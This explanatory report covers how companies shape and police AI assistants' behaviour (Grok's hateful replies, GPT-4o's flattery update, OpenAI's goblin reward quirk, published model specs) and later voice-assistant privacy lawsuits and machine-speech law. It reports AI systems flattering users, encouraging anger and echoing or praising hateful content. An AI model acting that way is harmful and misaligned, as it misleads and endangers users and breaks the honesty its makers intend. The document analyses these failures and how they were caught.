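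Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relayed xAI's account that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back old instructions. To find which ones affected Grok's behaviour, engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether the behaviour changed. They identified three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

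Matching a user's tone is ordinary advice for a friendly chatbot, so a manager might approve any of these lines, but the advice led Grok to echo hateful posts. To catch this, reviewers would have to test the instructions on the sort of posts people write on X, including the worst, because polite questions would not reveal the problem.

xAI removed the old instructions and restructured the system. Musk still found instructions too weak for what he wanted. He wrote on July 12 that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, as Maginative (2025) reported. A system prompt can steer a model, but it can't remove what the model has learned.

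### Filters on output

An output filter is software that checks a reply and can withhold it. The company can make it stricter without changing the model, and it works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. As with a safety classifier, a stricter filter also blocks more harmless replies.

Timing is the main difficulty for a voice assistant. A company can delete a chatbot's written replies, as X appears to have done with many of Grok's messages about South Africa, according to The Decoder. It cannot take back what a speaker has already said aloud. The filter therefore has to check the whole reply first, which delays it, or approve it piece by piece with less context. A filter working piece by piece could have approved most of the penny challenge before reaching the coin, which came at the very end of the sentence.

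Counting how often a filter or classifier flags content also helps companies judge a new model. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of replies, but withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The company could respond without first working out which change had caused the increase.

### Training on rated replies

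Training changes the model itself, so it can correct a tendency that appears in many different wordings. Companies can base training on more than reviewers' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several reward signals, the scores that training tries to raise. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets.

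In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter people, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how fresh the model's data was. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that in combination they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

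An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for a share w of the total, the two totals are:

honest: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. If w starts at 0.2 and one change raises it to 0.3, the honest reply still scores higher, so a test of that change shows no problem. A second change of the same size would also pass if tested on its own. With both changes in place, w is 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.72 against the honest reply's 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

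Catching this problem would have required testing the combined model for flattery, and OpenAI's launch checks included no such test. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Going back to an old version is much faster than training a new one, but it discards whatever the update had improved. OpenAI added tests for flattery and said it would block future launches over behaviour problems, even when its metrics look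 good.

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI had trained the model to adopt this personality with a reward for playful language. The reward scored replies that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

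Responses written under the Nerdy instructions made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. But mentions also grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. OpenAI suspects that the model's own rewarded replies went into later training data and taught it to use such words more.

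OpenAI first measured the increase in November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked that the check include goblins. Use of the word had risen by 175 percent. OpenAI found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026, then retired Nerdy, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too, so it relied on an instruction for that model instead. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* explained that people learned of this when OpenAI published the instructions for its coding tool, Codex. Those instructions twice told the model not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

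Mentions of goblins do little harm, but a reward could spread a political slant or a false belief in the same way, and either would be much harder to count than a single unusual word.

### How long faults last

| Fault | Who noticed | Time until the company stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa's penny challenge, 2021 | A child's mother | About a day after the mother's post |
| Alexa on Trump and Harris, 2024 | Users on X | Two hours after the video |
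| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Some testers before launch, then users and OpenAI's monitoring | About five days after the release began |
| Grok on South Africa, 2025 | Users and a New York Times reporter | A few hours after the change |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, 2025 | xAI's staff, by the company's account | 16 hours after the update |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Users and OpenAI employees | Several months |

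Amazon looks quickest here partly because both of its times are measured from a public complaint. Alexa could have been giving answers that favored Harris for up to six weeks before the video. Trump's spokesman, Steven Cheung, argued that Amazon would never have caught the error if nobody had posted about it. He was partisan, but he was probably right, because there were only five requests a day and no test that compared candidates.

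xAI said it saw the offensive replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. Sixteen hours after the update would have been about three in the afternoon, so Grok may have gone on posting for several hours while engineers searched for the cause. Pausing it first would have limited the harm.

Faults that a screenshot can't show may last longer. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 spends on a problem in its "Extended" setting, and restored it on February 4. Users could have received worse answers for more than three weeks without any single reply looking wrong.

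### Deliberate choice or unforeseen error

Apple chose Siri's replies on feminism and said its approach was "to be factual with inclusive responses rather than offer opinions". Sam Smethers, who ran the Fawcett Society, a British women's rights group, objected that anyone who believes in equality is a feminist. Engadget argued that trying to be neutral is itself a political stance. Apple could reply that an assistant used by people of every opinion has to say something, and that a reply that offends few of them is a reasonable default.

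The Alexa case is harder to classify. Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon's chief executive that many conservatives saw Alexa's answers as "exhibit A" of the technology industry's bias (Graham (2024)). Amazon called the answers an error. The missing refusal for Harris explains why Alexa treated the two candidates differently, without any political motive. It may also explain why Alexa gave reasons not to vote for Trump, since the refusal for questions about supporting him may not have covered questions about opposing him. Asking Alexa for reasons not to vote for Harris would have helped to test this. But Amazon chose to refuse such questions, to write refusals for the most common ones first, and to let a language model answer the rest.

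The evidence for deliberate steering is stronger with Grok. The February instruction protected Musk and Trump from criticism, and the May replies took up a theme that Musk had often raised. Both leaned towards the owner's views, which would be odd if they were random mistakes. xAI attributed each to an employee acting against its wishes, which outsiders can't verify. Before the July episode, xAI had also openly told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as PolitiFact noted, although the company blamed the old instructions for what followed.

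Other evidence points to error. A company that wanted to spread a view about South Africa would be unlikely to insert it into answers about baseball. Grok 4, the next version, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to The Decoder, the model most likely inferred, without being told, that Musk's views were relevant because he owned the company that made it.

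Both readings can be true. Someone at xAI once deliberately wrote an instruction that Grok shouldn't fear giving offence. By the company's account, the July update restored that line by accident, and probably nobody there wanted Grok to praise Hitler. OpenAI likewise chose to reward replies that users liked, and its model then began flattering them, which the company probably didn't intend.

### One known answer and all possible answers

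Amazon could confirm its fix for Harris by asking the question again, because a hand-written refusal is the same every time. Generated replies vary, so one good answer is weak evidence that a fault is gone. If a model still answers a question wrongly 5 percent of the time, an engineer who asks it ten times has a 60 percent chance of missing the fault. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, and that tests only one wording of one question.

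Alexa's refusals also apply only to direct questions about whom to support. A chatbot can affect opinions through how it describes people, and nobody at the company writes those descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 US election. After Harris replaced Biden, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". They associated Harris more with "charismatic" and Trump more with "trustworthy". The researchers cautioned that news events had not necessarily caused these shifts. Blocking the question "Who should I vote for?" would not have affected them.

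OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Companies therefore use general principles to try to control answers they haven't seen, and some now publish those principles.

### What published rules let outsiders check

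OpenAI has published its response rules, the Model Spec, since 2024. They rank instructions by authority. Nobody can override the highest rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb. Users can change defaults, but some only by asking explicitly. For example, the model may pick up a preferred tone from the conversation, but it should stay objective unless the user clearly requests a one-sided answer. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives a case from the latest version, in which a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision should still get both sides' arguments.

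Staying neutral by describing both sides gives the user more information than Amazon's refusals or Siri's deflections do. It is also harder, because the model has to describe both sides fairly in new words every time.

Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants from Claude in a constitution, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe as crucial to Claude's training (*Claude’s Constitution*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced an earlier version partly because Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations. The new version is 84 pages long and explains the reasons behind its values. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that its main intended reader is Claude itself. OpenAI, by contrast, writes its Model Spec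 mainly for people.

Published rules let outsiders tell a fault from a policy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when GPT-4o began to flatter users, so they could show that the model was breaking the company's rules. Alexa's users had no such rules to consult in 2024, and Amazon declined to tell The Washington Post whether Alexa was allowed to answer political questions.

Outsiders can also follow changes to the Model Spec in OpenAI's public log. When OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He criticized OpenAI for moving its rule on controlling side effects, such as irreversible actions, from the highest level to one that users can override. In March, OpenAI had also released test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, so other people can measure how well a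 model complies.

People outside the company can't see how it produces an assistant's behaviour. OpenAI says the Model Spec sets out how it wants the model to behave, but doesn't cover every detail of training or the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and enforcement. Someone who read the whole document in 2025 would not have learned that a training reward favoured mentions of goblins. Project Lily's style criteria became public only through a leak.

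Publishing Grok's system prompt exposed xAI's protection of Musk and Trump, but not everything that shaped the chatbot's answers. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named the two men as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the instructions hadn't changed. The company may have altered the model in some other way. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

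OpenAI promises never to deliberately undermine objectivity through system messages in its own products. That would rule out an instruction like xAI's from February. Outsiders can verify the promise only where they can read the messages, which don't show how training has shaped the assistant's answers.

The public may not even know that a company's written rules for its assistant exist. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that the model had learned the text in training and that Anthropic confirmed it was genuine. Anthropic published the full constitution soon afterwards. It is more than ten times as long as that model's published system prompt, so anyone who had studied only the prompt would have missed most of what Anthropic had written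 to guide the model. The constitution covers only Anthropic's main general-purpose models.

OpenAI organized the latest Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and removed most of the detailed advice on style, arguing that style should follow each user's preferences (Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026)). In this respect, outsiders have less to check, because whether an answer shows "care" is much more open to argument than its length or number of emojis. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully follow the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

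On the same day, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to flatter people less, 18 months after it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update for the same fault. According to the release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the change applies only to people who use ChatGPT without an account, on the free plan or on the cheaper Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they reach their message limit and ChatGPT switches them to another model. The same public rules therefore apply to two differently adjusted versions of GPT-6. OpenAI doesn't explain in the note how it made the change or how much either version still flatters people.

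## What courts and regulators have found and required

Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, and regulators can demand answers, even when the company's published rules leave out most of its monitoring. In the United States, much of the legal action over voice assistants has been through class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The disputes are mainly about whether the company told users what it recorded, whether they consented, whether an accidental recording is an illegal interception, and who else may receive the recordings.

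A ruling in *Garner v. Amazon*, which Alexa users brought in 2021, deals with the first three at length. In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle allowed people who had registered an Alexa device to sue as a nationwide class under Washington State's Consumer Protection Act. On March 31, 2026, he dismissed that claim but let three people continue with claims under wiretap laws, which restrict the secret recording of conversations. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives his reasons. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial on points where the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Lasnik therefore had to read the evidence in the users' favour, and he assumed some things against Amazon without finding them true.

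### What the evidence showed about false wakes

The users pointed to evidence that an Alexa device wakes by mistake one to three times a month on average. According to the order, a device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, and about one decision in a million is a false wake, which gives a consistent figure of 2.4 a month. Lasnik also wrote that about 1 in 100 recordings was a false wake. If both rates are right, a typical device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day.

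An Alexa device's error rate can be given as one in a million, which sounds negligible, or as one in 100. The second figure is more useful for judging privacy because it is based only on the occasions when Amazon received audio. At ten million requests an hour, a low estimate of Alexa's traffic, 1 percent would be 100,000 accidental recordings an hour, or 72 million a month. The users' total of "hundreds of millions" since Alexa's launch therefore looks too low, unless it covers only some customers.

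The monthly average is far below the roughly one false wake a day that laboratory tests suggested for the worst speakers near a television. Many real devices are in quiet rooms, so the average can be low even if some households get many more false wakes. Lasnik similarly noted that someone in the home might be named Alexa or drive a Lexus.

Amazon internally called false wakes "exceedingly rare", but it decided not to describe them publicly as "very rare" because most people would eventually experience one. It did tell Consumer Reports that they happen "in rare cases". Amazon denied wrongdoing throughout and, according to ConsumerAffairs, argued that there was no evidence Alexa had ever captured any plaintiff's conversation.

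### Why the class lost its consumer claims

To win under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, a person must prove that an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce affected the public interest and caused injury to the person's business or property. An act can be deceptive even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone, as long as the overall impression it gives could mislead a substantial part of the public. The table shows how Lasnik dealt with each complaint.

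| What the users said Amazon concealed | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| False wakes, how often they happen, and the audio from just before the wake word | Amazon disclosed the first and last, and never misled customers about the rate |
| Keeping, using and reviewing false wakes | Amazon disclosed this from at least 2019; he assumed it had misled people for part of the time |
| Keeping data indefinitely and using it for other services | Amazon disclosed that it kept the data and used it to improve its services |
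| Failing to delete recordings, and keeping transcripts | He assumed that Amazon's promise to delete was misleading |
| Weak security | The users identified no misleading statement |

Two complaints survived this stage, but both failed because the users could not prove that Amazon's conduct had injured them. None of the users said they had tried to delete a recording, and Amazon produced undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed any false wakes from their accounts.

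That evidence shows very little about human review in general. Suppose a household's speaker woke by mistake 100 times over several years, and reviewers heard 0.2 percent of all recordings, the share Google gave for its own assistant in 2019. The chance that they heard at least one of the 100 accidental recordings would be about 18 percent. For any particular household, reviewers most likely heard none, even if they hear thousands of accidental recordings a day from other households.

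The users' remaining argument was that before 2019 Amazon had taken valuable voice data from false wakes without paying for it. Lasnik assumed that this was an injury, but the users offered no evidence that they had read Amazon's disclosures. If they hadn't, misleading statements in those documents could not have caused the loss.

The judge had already counted Amazon's published FAQs among its disclosures, although customers did not have to accept them. He reasoned that because the users complained of an omission, he had to consider all the information that Amazon had made easy to find. Each step makes sense separately, since the first concerns the public in general and the second concerns the people suing. Together they are hard on customers who never read the terms, because accurate statements in an unread document still help the company, while customers suffer no legally recognized harm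 from misleading ones.

Lasnik relied on an earlier case, *Gray v. Amazon*, in which two Alexa users objected to advertising based on their requests. The Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of that case, but its decision is not binding precedent. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Alexa Ad Targeting*, the judges agreed that Amazon's privacy notice had disclosed the practice.

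In April 2026, the Garner users asked Lasnik to reinstate the class claim. They argued that he had ignored competing evidence about how clear the disclosures were, according to *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims* (Riley, 2026). Amazon opposed the request on May 15. Law360's running list of coverage, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, ends with Amazon's opposition and includes no decision.

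### When an accidental recording may be an interception

The wiretap claims came from people who said someone else in their home had registered the device. In 2022 Lasnik had dismissed the registered users' wiretap claims because they had consented to recording when they set up Alexa, but the others had not agreed to anything. He wrote that when Alexa records a conversation not addressed to it, Amazon could be "an interloper rather than a party to the communication", according to Law Street Media's *Consumers Score Partial Victory Against Amazon in ‘Alexa’ Voice Recording Privacy Suit*.

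The distinction matters because US federal law lets a party to a conversation record it. Amazon is a party when someone asks Alexa about the weather, but it may not be when the device mistakes a word in a couple's argument for "Alexa". The 2026 order ended the wiretap claims of three of the six remaining plaintiffs.

| Person and state | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kaeli Garner, California | Dismissed | Had registered a device |
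| Ronald Johnson, Pennsylvania | Dismissed | Had registered a device |
| Michael McNealy, New Hampshire | Dismissed | Had authorized his wife to set one up for them both |
| Lorlie Tesoriero, Washington | State and federal claims continue for false wakes, the state claim only for those before the lawsuit | No proof that she knew of the risk before she sued |
| Ricky Babani, Florida | State claim continues, and federal claim for false wakes | Amazon had not analysed Florida's law separately |
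| Caron Watkins, Maryland | State claim continues, and federal claim for false wakes | Amazon had not analysed Maryland's law separately |

The Florida and Maryland claims survived mainly because of a gap in Amazon's argument, so their survival is weak evidence that they would succeed at trial.

Amazon wrote its terms to cover everyone who uses Alexa under the customer's account. Lasnik held that the terms did not bind the three remaining people, because a person does not accept the buyer's contract by using an appliance that someone else bought.

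Amazon also argued that Tesoriero had consented by living with the device. It cited a case where Washington's highest court found that a man who used email and a chat service had accepted that they would record his messages. Lasnik accepted this argument for commands to Alexa, since the device cannot work without recording them. But a false wake captures a conversation that involved no technology until the device activated. Tesoriero had created a voice profile and told the device how to address her, but neither proved that she knew it could record other conversations.

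Once she had sued, she knew about false wakes and went on living with the speaker, so Lasnik held that she had consented to any later ones. By the same logic, someone in Washington who learns about false wakes from the news and keeps the speaker might lose the right to sue over them.

Amazon also argued that recordings from false wakes are too short or garbled to count as private conversations. The judge saw some merit in this, because Washington's courts exclude unintelligible sounds, but the question would have to be settled one recording at a time.

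The hardest issue under federal law is intent, because the law forbids only intentional interception. Amazon can argue that it doesn't want false wakes and built a second check to cut them short. The users can respond that Amazon sold the devices knowing that about one recording in 100 would be accidental, that it kept those recordings, and that its engineers set the threshold for waking. Lasnik left the question of intent for trial, along with whether the three people should have expected to be recorded.

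In 2025 Judge Lasnik refused to certify a class of people who had not registered an Alexa device, so they can sue Amazon only for themselves. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), they had offered no method for counting how many unauthorized recordings Amazon had made of each person. An account's history shows when a device recorded but does not reliably identify everyone in the room.

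Recognizing people by their voices might help, but it raises another legal problem. A federal judge in Illinois has certified a class of 1.2 million Alexa users who say Amazon's voice ID feature broke the state's biometric data law, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025). The two sides planned to meet a mediator on October 29, 2026. They had not settled by October 7, when Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025) was last updated.

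### The Google and Apple settlements

*Kumandan v. Google* began in July 2019, the same month Belgian journalists revealed leaked Google Assistant recordings. The users who sued alleged that the assistant had activated by mistake and recorded private conversations, that Google had passed some recordings to outside reviewers, and that it had used them for advertising. In December 2022, Judge Beth Labson Freeman allowed buyers of Google's own devices to sue as a class, but not the wider group of people the assistant had recorded.

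Google agreed to pay $68 million before Judge Freeman ruled on its request for summary judgment. Freeman approved the deal on October 13, 2026. Mondaq reported that speaker buyers could expect about $18 to $56 each, and people who had only been recorded about $2 to $10. Freeman considered the difference fair because the second group would have had to get an earlier ruling overturned before it could win anything as a class.

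The lawyers received $22.7 million in fees and $1 million in expenses. That left about $44 million, before administrative costs, for 1.49 million claims, or less than $30 a claim. The buyers' class alone had 30 million members, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*, so at most about 5 percent of those eligible filed claims. Freeman took the small number of objections, seven, as a sign of support, though people with $56 or less at stake have little reason to fight a settlement.

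Google denied every allegation. It also said that its assistant sends no audio in standby mode, according to ETV Bharat's *Google To Pay $68 Million To Settle Privacy Lawsuit Over Assistant Recordings* (2026). That can be true even if false wakes happen, because a device that mistakes another sound for "Hey Google" leaves standby mode. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* said that the court had not decided for either side and that the settlement did not mean Google had broken any law. It listed only payments as benefits, so it gave users no assurance that Google would record less.

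In December 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a similar case over Siri, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The News International's *Google agrees to $68 million settlement over voice assistant spying lawsuit* reported that the deal received final approval in September 2025. Apple denied any wrongdoing, including recording conversations after Siri activated without the user's consent, sharing them with third parties or failing to delete them.

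Neither settlement establishes whether the company was at fault. Google said it settled to avoid the uncertainty, expense and distraction of more litigation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026). The amount, $68 million, doesn't show who was right either. The users' lawyers estimated that the buyers could have won between $120 million and $448.8 million at trial. Leaving aside legal costs and the second class, the settlement equals the expected value of a 57 percent chance of winning the lower sum or a 15 percent chance of winning the higher one.

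### Who else may receive a recording

The Google case ended before any court decided whether the company could lawfully send accidental recordings to outside reviewers, but courts have ruled on related questions about other AI products. Under California's wiretap law, a party to a conversation may use another company's software to record it. The software company then counts as an extension of its client, much like a tape recorder. Judges disagree about whether this still applies when the software company can also use the recordings for itself.

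In 2025 Judge Illston, in California, ruled in a case about ConverseNow, whose AI assistant took telephone orders for Domino's Pizza. The judge found that ConverseNow was plausibly a third party because it allegedly used the calls to improve its own product, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*. In August 2026 another judge took a similar view of Otter.ai, whose software joins and transcribes online meetings, according to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*. Users said Otter.ai trained its own models on the recordings. Both judges were deciding whether the cases could continue, so they took the allegations as true.

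A claim can fail even if it alleges that a company trained AI on calls. In October 2026, another federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google had trained AI on calls to Home Depot (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls*).

The reasoning in the Otter.ai case would probably protect a contractor that only labels voice assistant recordings for Google, but not one that also keeps them to train its own software. It would offer less protection when an assistant starts recording by mistake, because Google may not have been a party to the conversation.

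People who sue also need to know what the company recorded. One Otter.ai user's claim about confidential conversations was specific enough because the user described a call about medical information. Two others called their conversations only "private" or "sensitive", which was too vague. A judge dismissed a suit over Gemini's alleged access to emails and chats for a similar lack of detail but allowed the users to try again, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. Alexa customers can search their account history for false wakes, but visitors have no such record.

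### What European law requires companies to tell people

When a company collects people's data, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to tell them its purpose and legal basis, who will receive the data (or at least what kinds of recipient), and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. A regulator can enforce these duties without showing that anyone lost money.

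In August 2019, after the Belgian leak, Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened a procedure to impose a three-month ban on Google's staff and contractors reviewing Assistant recordings. Google's main European regulator was in Ireland, but the commissioner used a GDPR power that lets other national authorities take temporary measures in urgent cases. Google told the commissioner that it had paused reviews and would not resume them anywhere in the EU for at least three months. The Hamburg procedure led to a temporary change within weeks, while the American lawsuit over the same reviews took seven years.

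In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether removing names before sharing data affects the duty to inform people. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, but had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them.

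The court accepted that coded comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the writers. But the agency could identify them, and it had a duty to inform them when it collected the comments. Removing names can therefore reduce the recipient's obligations, but the collector must still name the recipient.

Constantin applied this to Project Lily, arguing that OpenAI had to inform users about its contractors even if they could not identify who wrote a chat. This is a reasonable reading, although the case arose under the EU's rules for its own institutions, which closely match the GDPR. It does not settle how prominent the information has to be. OpenAI's help page mentions service providers, but a regulator could still decide that too few users would find it.

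Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, €9 million of it for processing data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. Italian courts can reduce or annul such a fine.

In October 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed a criminal investigation into Apple's collection of Siri recordings. The human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme had filed a complaint that drew on testimony from Thomas Le Bonniec, who had reviewed recordings for an Apple contractor in Ireland. Opening an investigation does not establish that Apple broke the law, and the case may end without charges.

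### What each outside check can uncover

Lawsuits, regulators and researchers have all produced evidence about Alexa, but each has seen a different part of the system.

| | Lawsuits | Regulators | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Documents, data and testimony that a judge can order a company to produce | Documents and answers that the law lets them demand | Devices, network traffic and public information |
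| Example from Alexa | About 1 in 100 recordings is a false wake | 30,000 employees allegedly had access to recordings | Phrases such as "a lesson" can wake a speaker |
| Main weakness | Evidence has to bear on the claims, and much of it stays secret | They can investigate only a few companies | They cannot see what happens to a recording on the company's servers |
| Power to change practice | Courts can order payments and sometimes changes | Many can impose or seek fines and changes | None, except through publicity |

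Lawsuits can force companies to hand over large numbers of internal documents. According to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a page by the users' lawyers, the court ordered Amazon to produce potentially millions of documents because the company had defined relevance too narrowly. Law360 also reported that a judge criticized Amazon in 2024 for improperly claiming that business documents were confidential legal advice. The public still sees only part of what the lawyers see, and even the Google settlement agreement in the public file is redacted.

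Regulators and people who sue can also describe the same employee access differently. The Garner users complained that hundreds of Amazon employees had access to their data, far fewer than the FTC's figure of 30,000. Unlike a regulator, which can investigate access across a whole company, people who sue have to connect that access to a legal claim of their own.

Researchers can repeat their tests whenever the software changes, without needing an injured customer or a judge. Their work can also lead to a lawsuit. The two users in *Gray v. Amazon* sued after university researchers studied Alexa, according to MediaPost's *Court Turns Away Amazon Users In Battle Over Ad Targeting*.

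No US federal or EU law appears to require an independent audit of the everyday monitoring of assistants. The GDPR lets regulators audit a company but doesn't require companies to hire outside auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act does require annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, but these audits test compliance with the act.

California's privacy regulations require some businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits. The largest must complete their first by April 2028. These audits cover controls on who can open personal data, so they could reveal the kind of excessive access that the FTC alleged at Amazon. The auditor may be an employee if they are independent of the work under review. The audits don't test whether reviewers' ratings are accurate or how many dangerous conversations a safety classifier misses.

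## Whether control makes the company the speaker

The lawsuits over false wakes were about what assistants record. When someone sues over what an assistant said, the court also has to decide how the words relate to the company that runs it. People often ask whether the company is "the speaker", which mixes up three separate questions: who caused the words, whose message they express, and who is responsible for any harm.

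For a hand-written reply, the answer to all three questions is the company. Apple's staff wrote Siri's line about all voices being equal, Apple wanted Siri to say it, and Apple would have to defend it. In the penny challenge, by contrast, Amazon's software caused Alexa to suggest the dare, but the words came from an article that warned against it, and nobody at Amazon wanted a child to try it. If the girl had got a shock, Amazon might still have been liable without being the speaker, just as a carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes.

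The question of whose message a reply expresses matters most in the United States, where the First Amendment to the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, whether through laws or through the damages that courts award. Companies therefore have a reason to argue that their assistants' replies are protected speech. But the protection has limits, and courts can still order a newspaper to pay damages for some libels.

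### Tools, publishers and listeners

Tim Wu argued in *Machine Speech* (2013) that communicating something is not enough to earn constitutional protection for speech. A car alarm sounds when its sensors are triggered, and everyone nearby understands the message, but Wu considered it absurd to give the alarm constitutional rights. He found that US courts tend not to protect businesses that merely carry or process other people's words, such as telephone companies and typewriter makers. Ernest Hemingway may have written *The Sun Also Rises* on a Royal typewriter, but Royal had no part in choosing what he wrote. Courts also tend not to protect tools that provide information for carrying out a task, such as navigational charts. They do protect newspapers, whose editors knowingly select what they print and stand behind it.

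The closest example to a modern assistant in Wu's article is the "automated concierge", software that recommends music or restaurants. If it only works out what the user already likes, Wu would call it a tool. If it recommends French restaurants because its programmer prefers French cooking, it is probably speech. By this test, Alexa is a tool when it sets a timer, and Siri's line on feminism is speech. A language model's answer about politics fits neither description well, because it goes beyond the user's tastes but may not reflect anything a programmer believes.

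Truth on the Market's *Constitutional Dynamism* (2013), a reply to Wu, asked whether more editing means more constitutional protection. On Wu's account it often does, so a company could, oddly, strengthen its defense by making its assistant more opinionated.

Other scholars focus on the audience. Massaro and Norton (2016), in *Siri-ously?*, argued that current free speech law may no longer require a human speaker. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski developed the point in *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0* (2017), arguing that courts increasingly justify free speech by its value to listeners and by the need to restrain the government, and that neither reason depends on what produced the words. The three scholars were writing about hypothetical machines that can think. But people can benefit from an answer whether or not the machine thinks, so much of the argument also applies to Alexa.

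*The Listener's First Amendment* supports this view with *Lamont*, a Supreme Court case about mail from abroad. The senders were foreign governments whose own rights were doubtful, but the Americans who wanted to read the mail could claim a right to receive it. A chatbot's user could likewise claim a right to receive its output, even if the chatbot has no rights.

*Against Theory, now with bots!* objects that a listener-based theory protects too much. If Siri answered every question with the same conspiracy theory and the average person found this useful, the theory would protect the answers. The First Amendment often protects people who spread conspiracy theories too, so this objection is less damaging than it sounds. A bigger limitation is that a listener's right to hear an answer does not make the company its author. Massaro and Norton pointed out that listeners' interests can justify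 regulating machine speech as well as protecting it. For example, someone who asks about the dose of a medicine wants an answer, but has an even stronger interest in not getting a false one.

Salib (2024) rejected the idea that AI output is protected speech and warned that protecting it could block safety laws. According to Salib, many earlier scholars assumed that such fluent text must be someone's speech and asked only whose it was. That assumption is doubtful when a model can produce opposing arguments for two users and nobody at the company has thought of either one.

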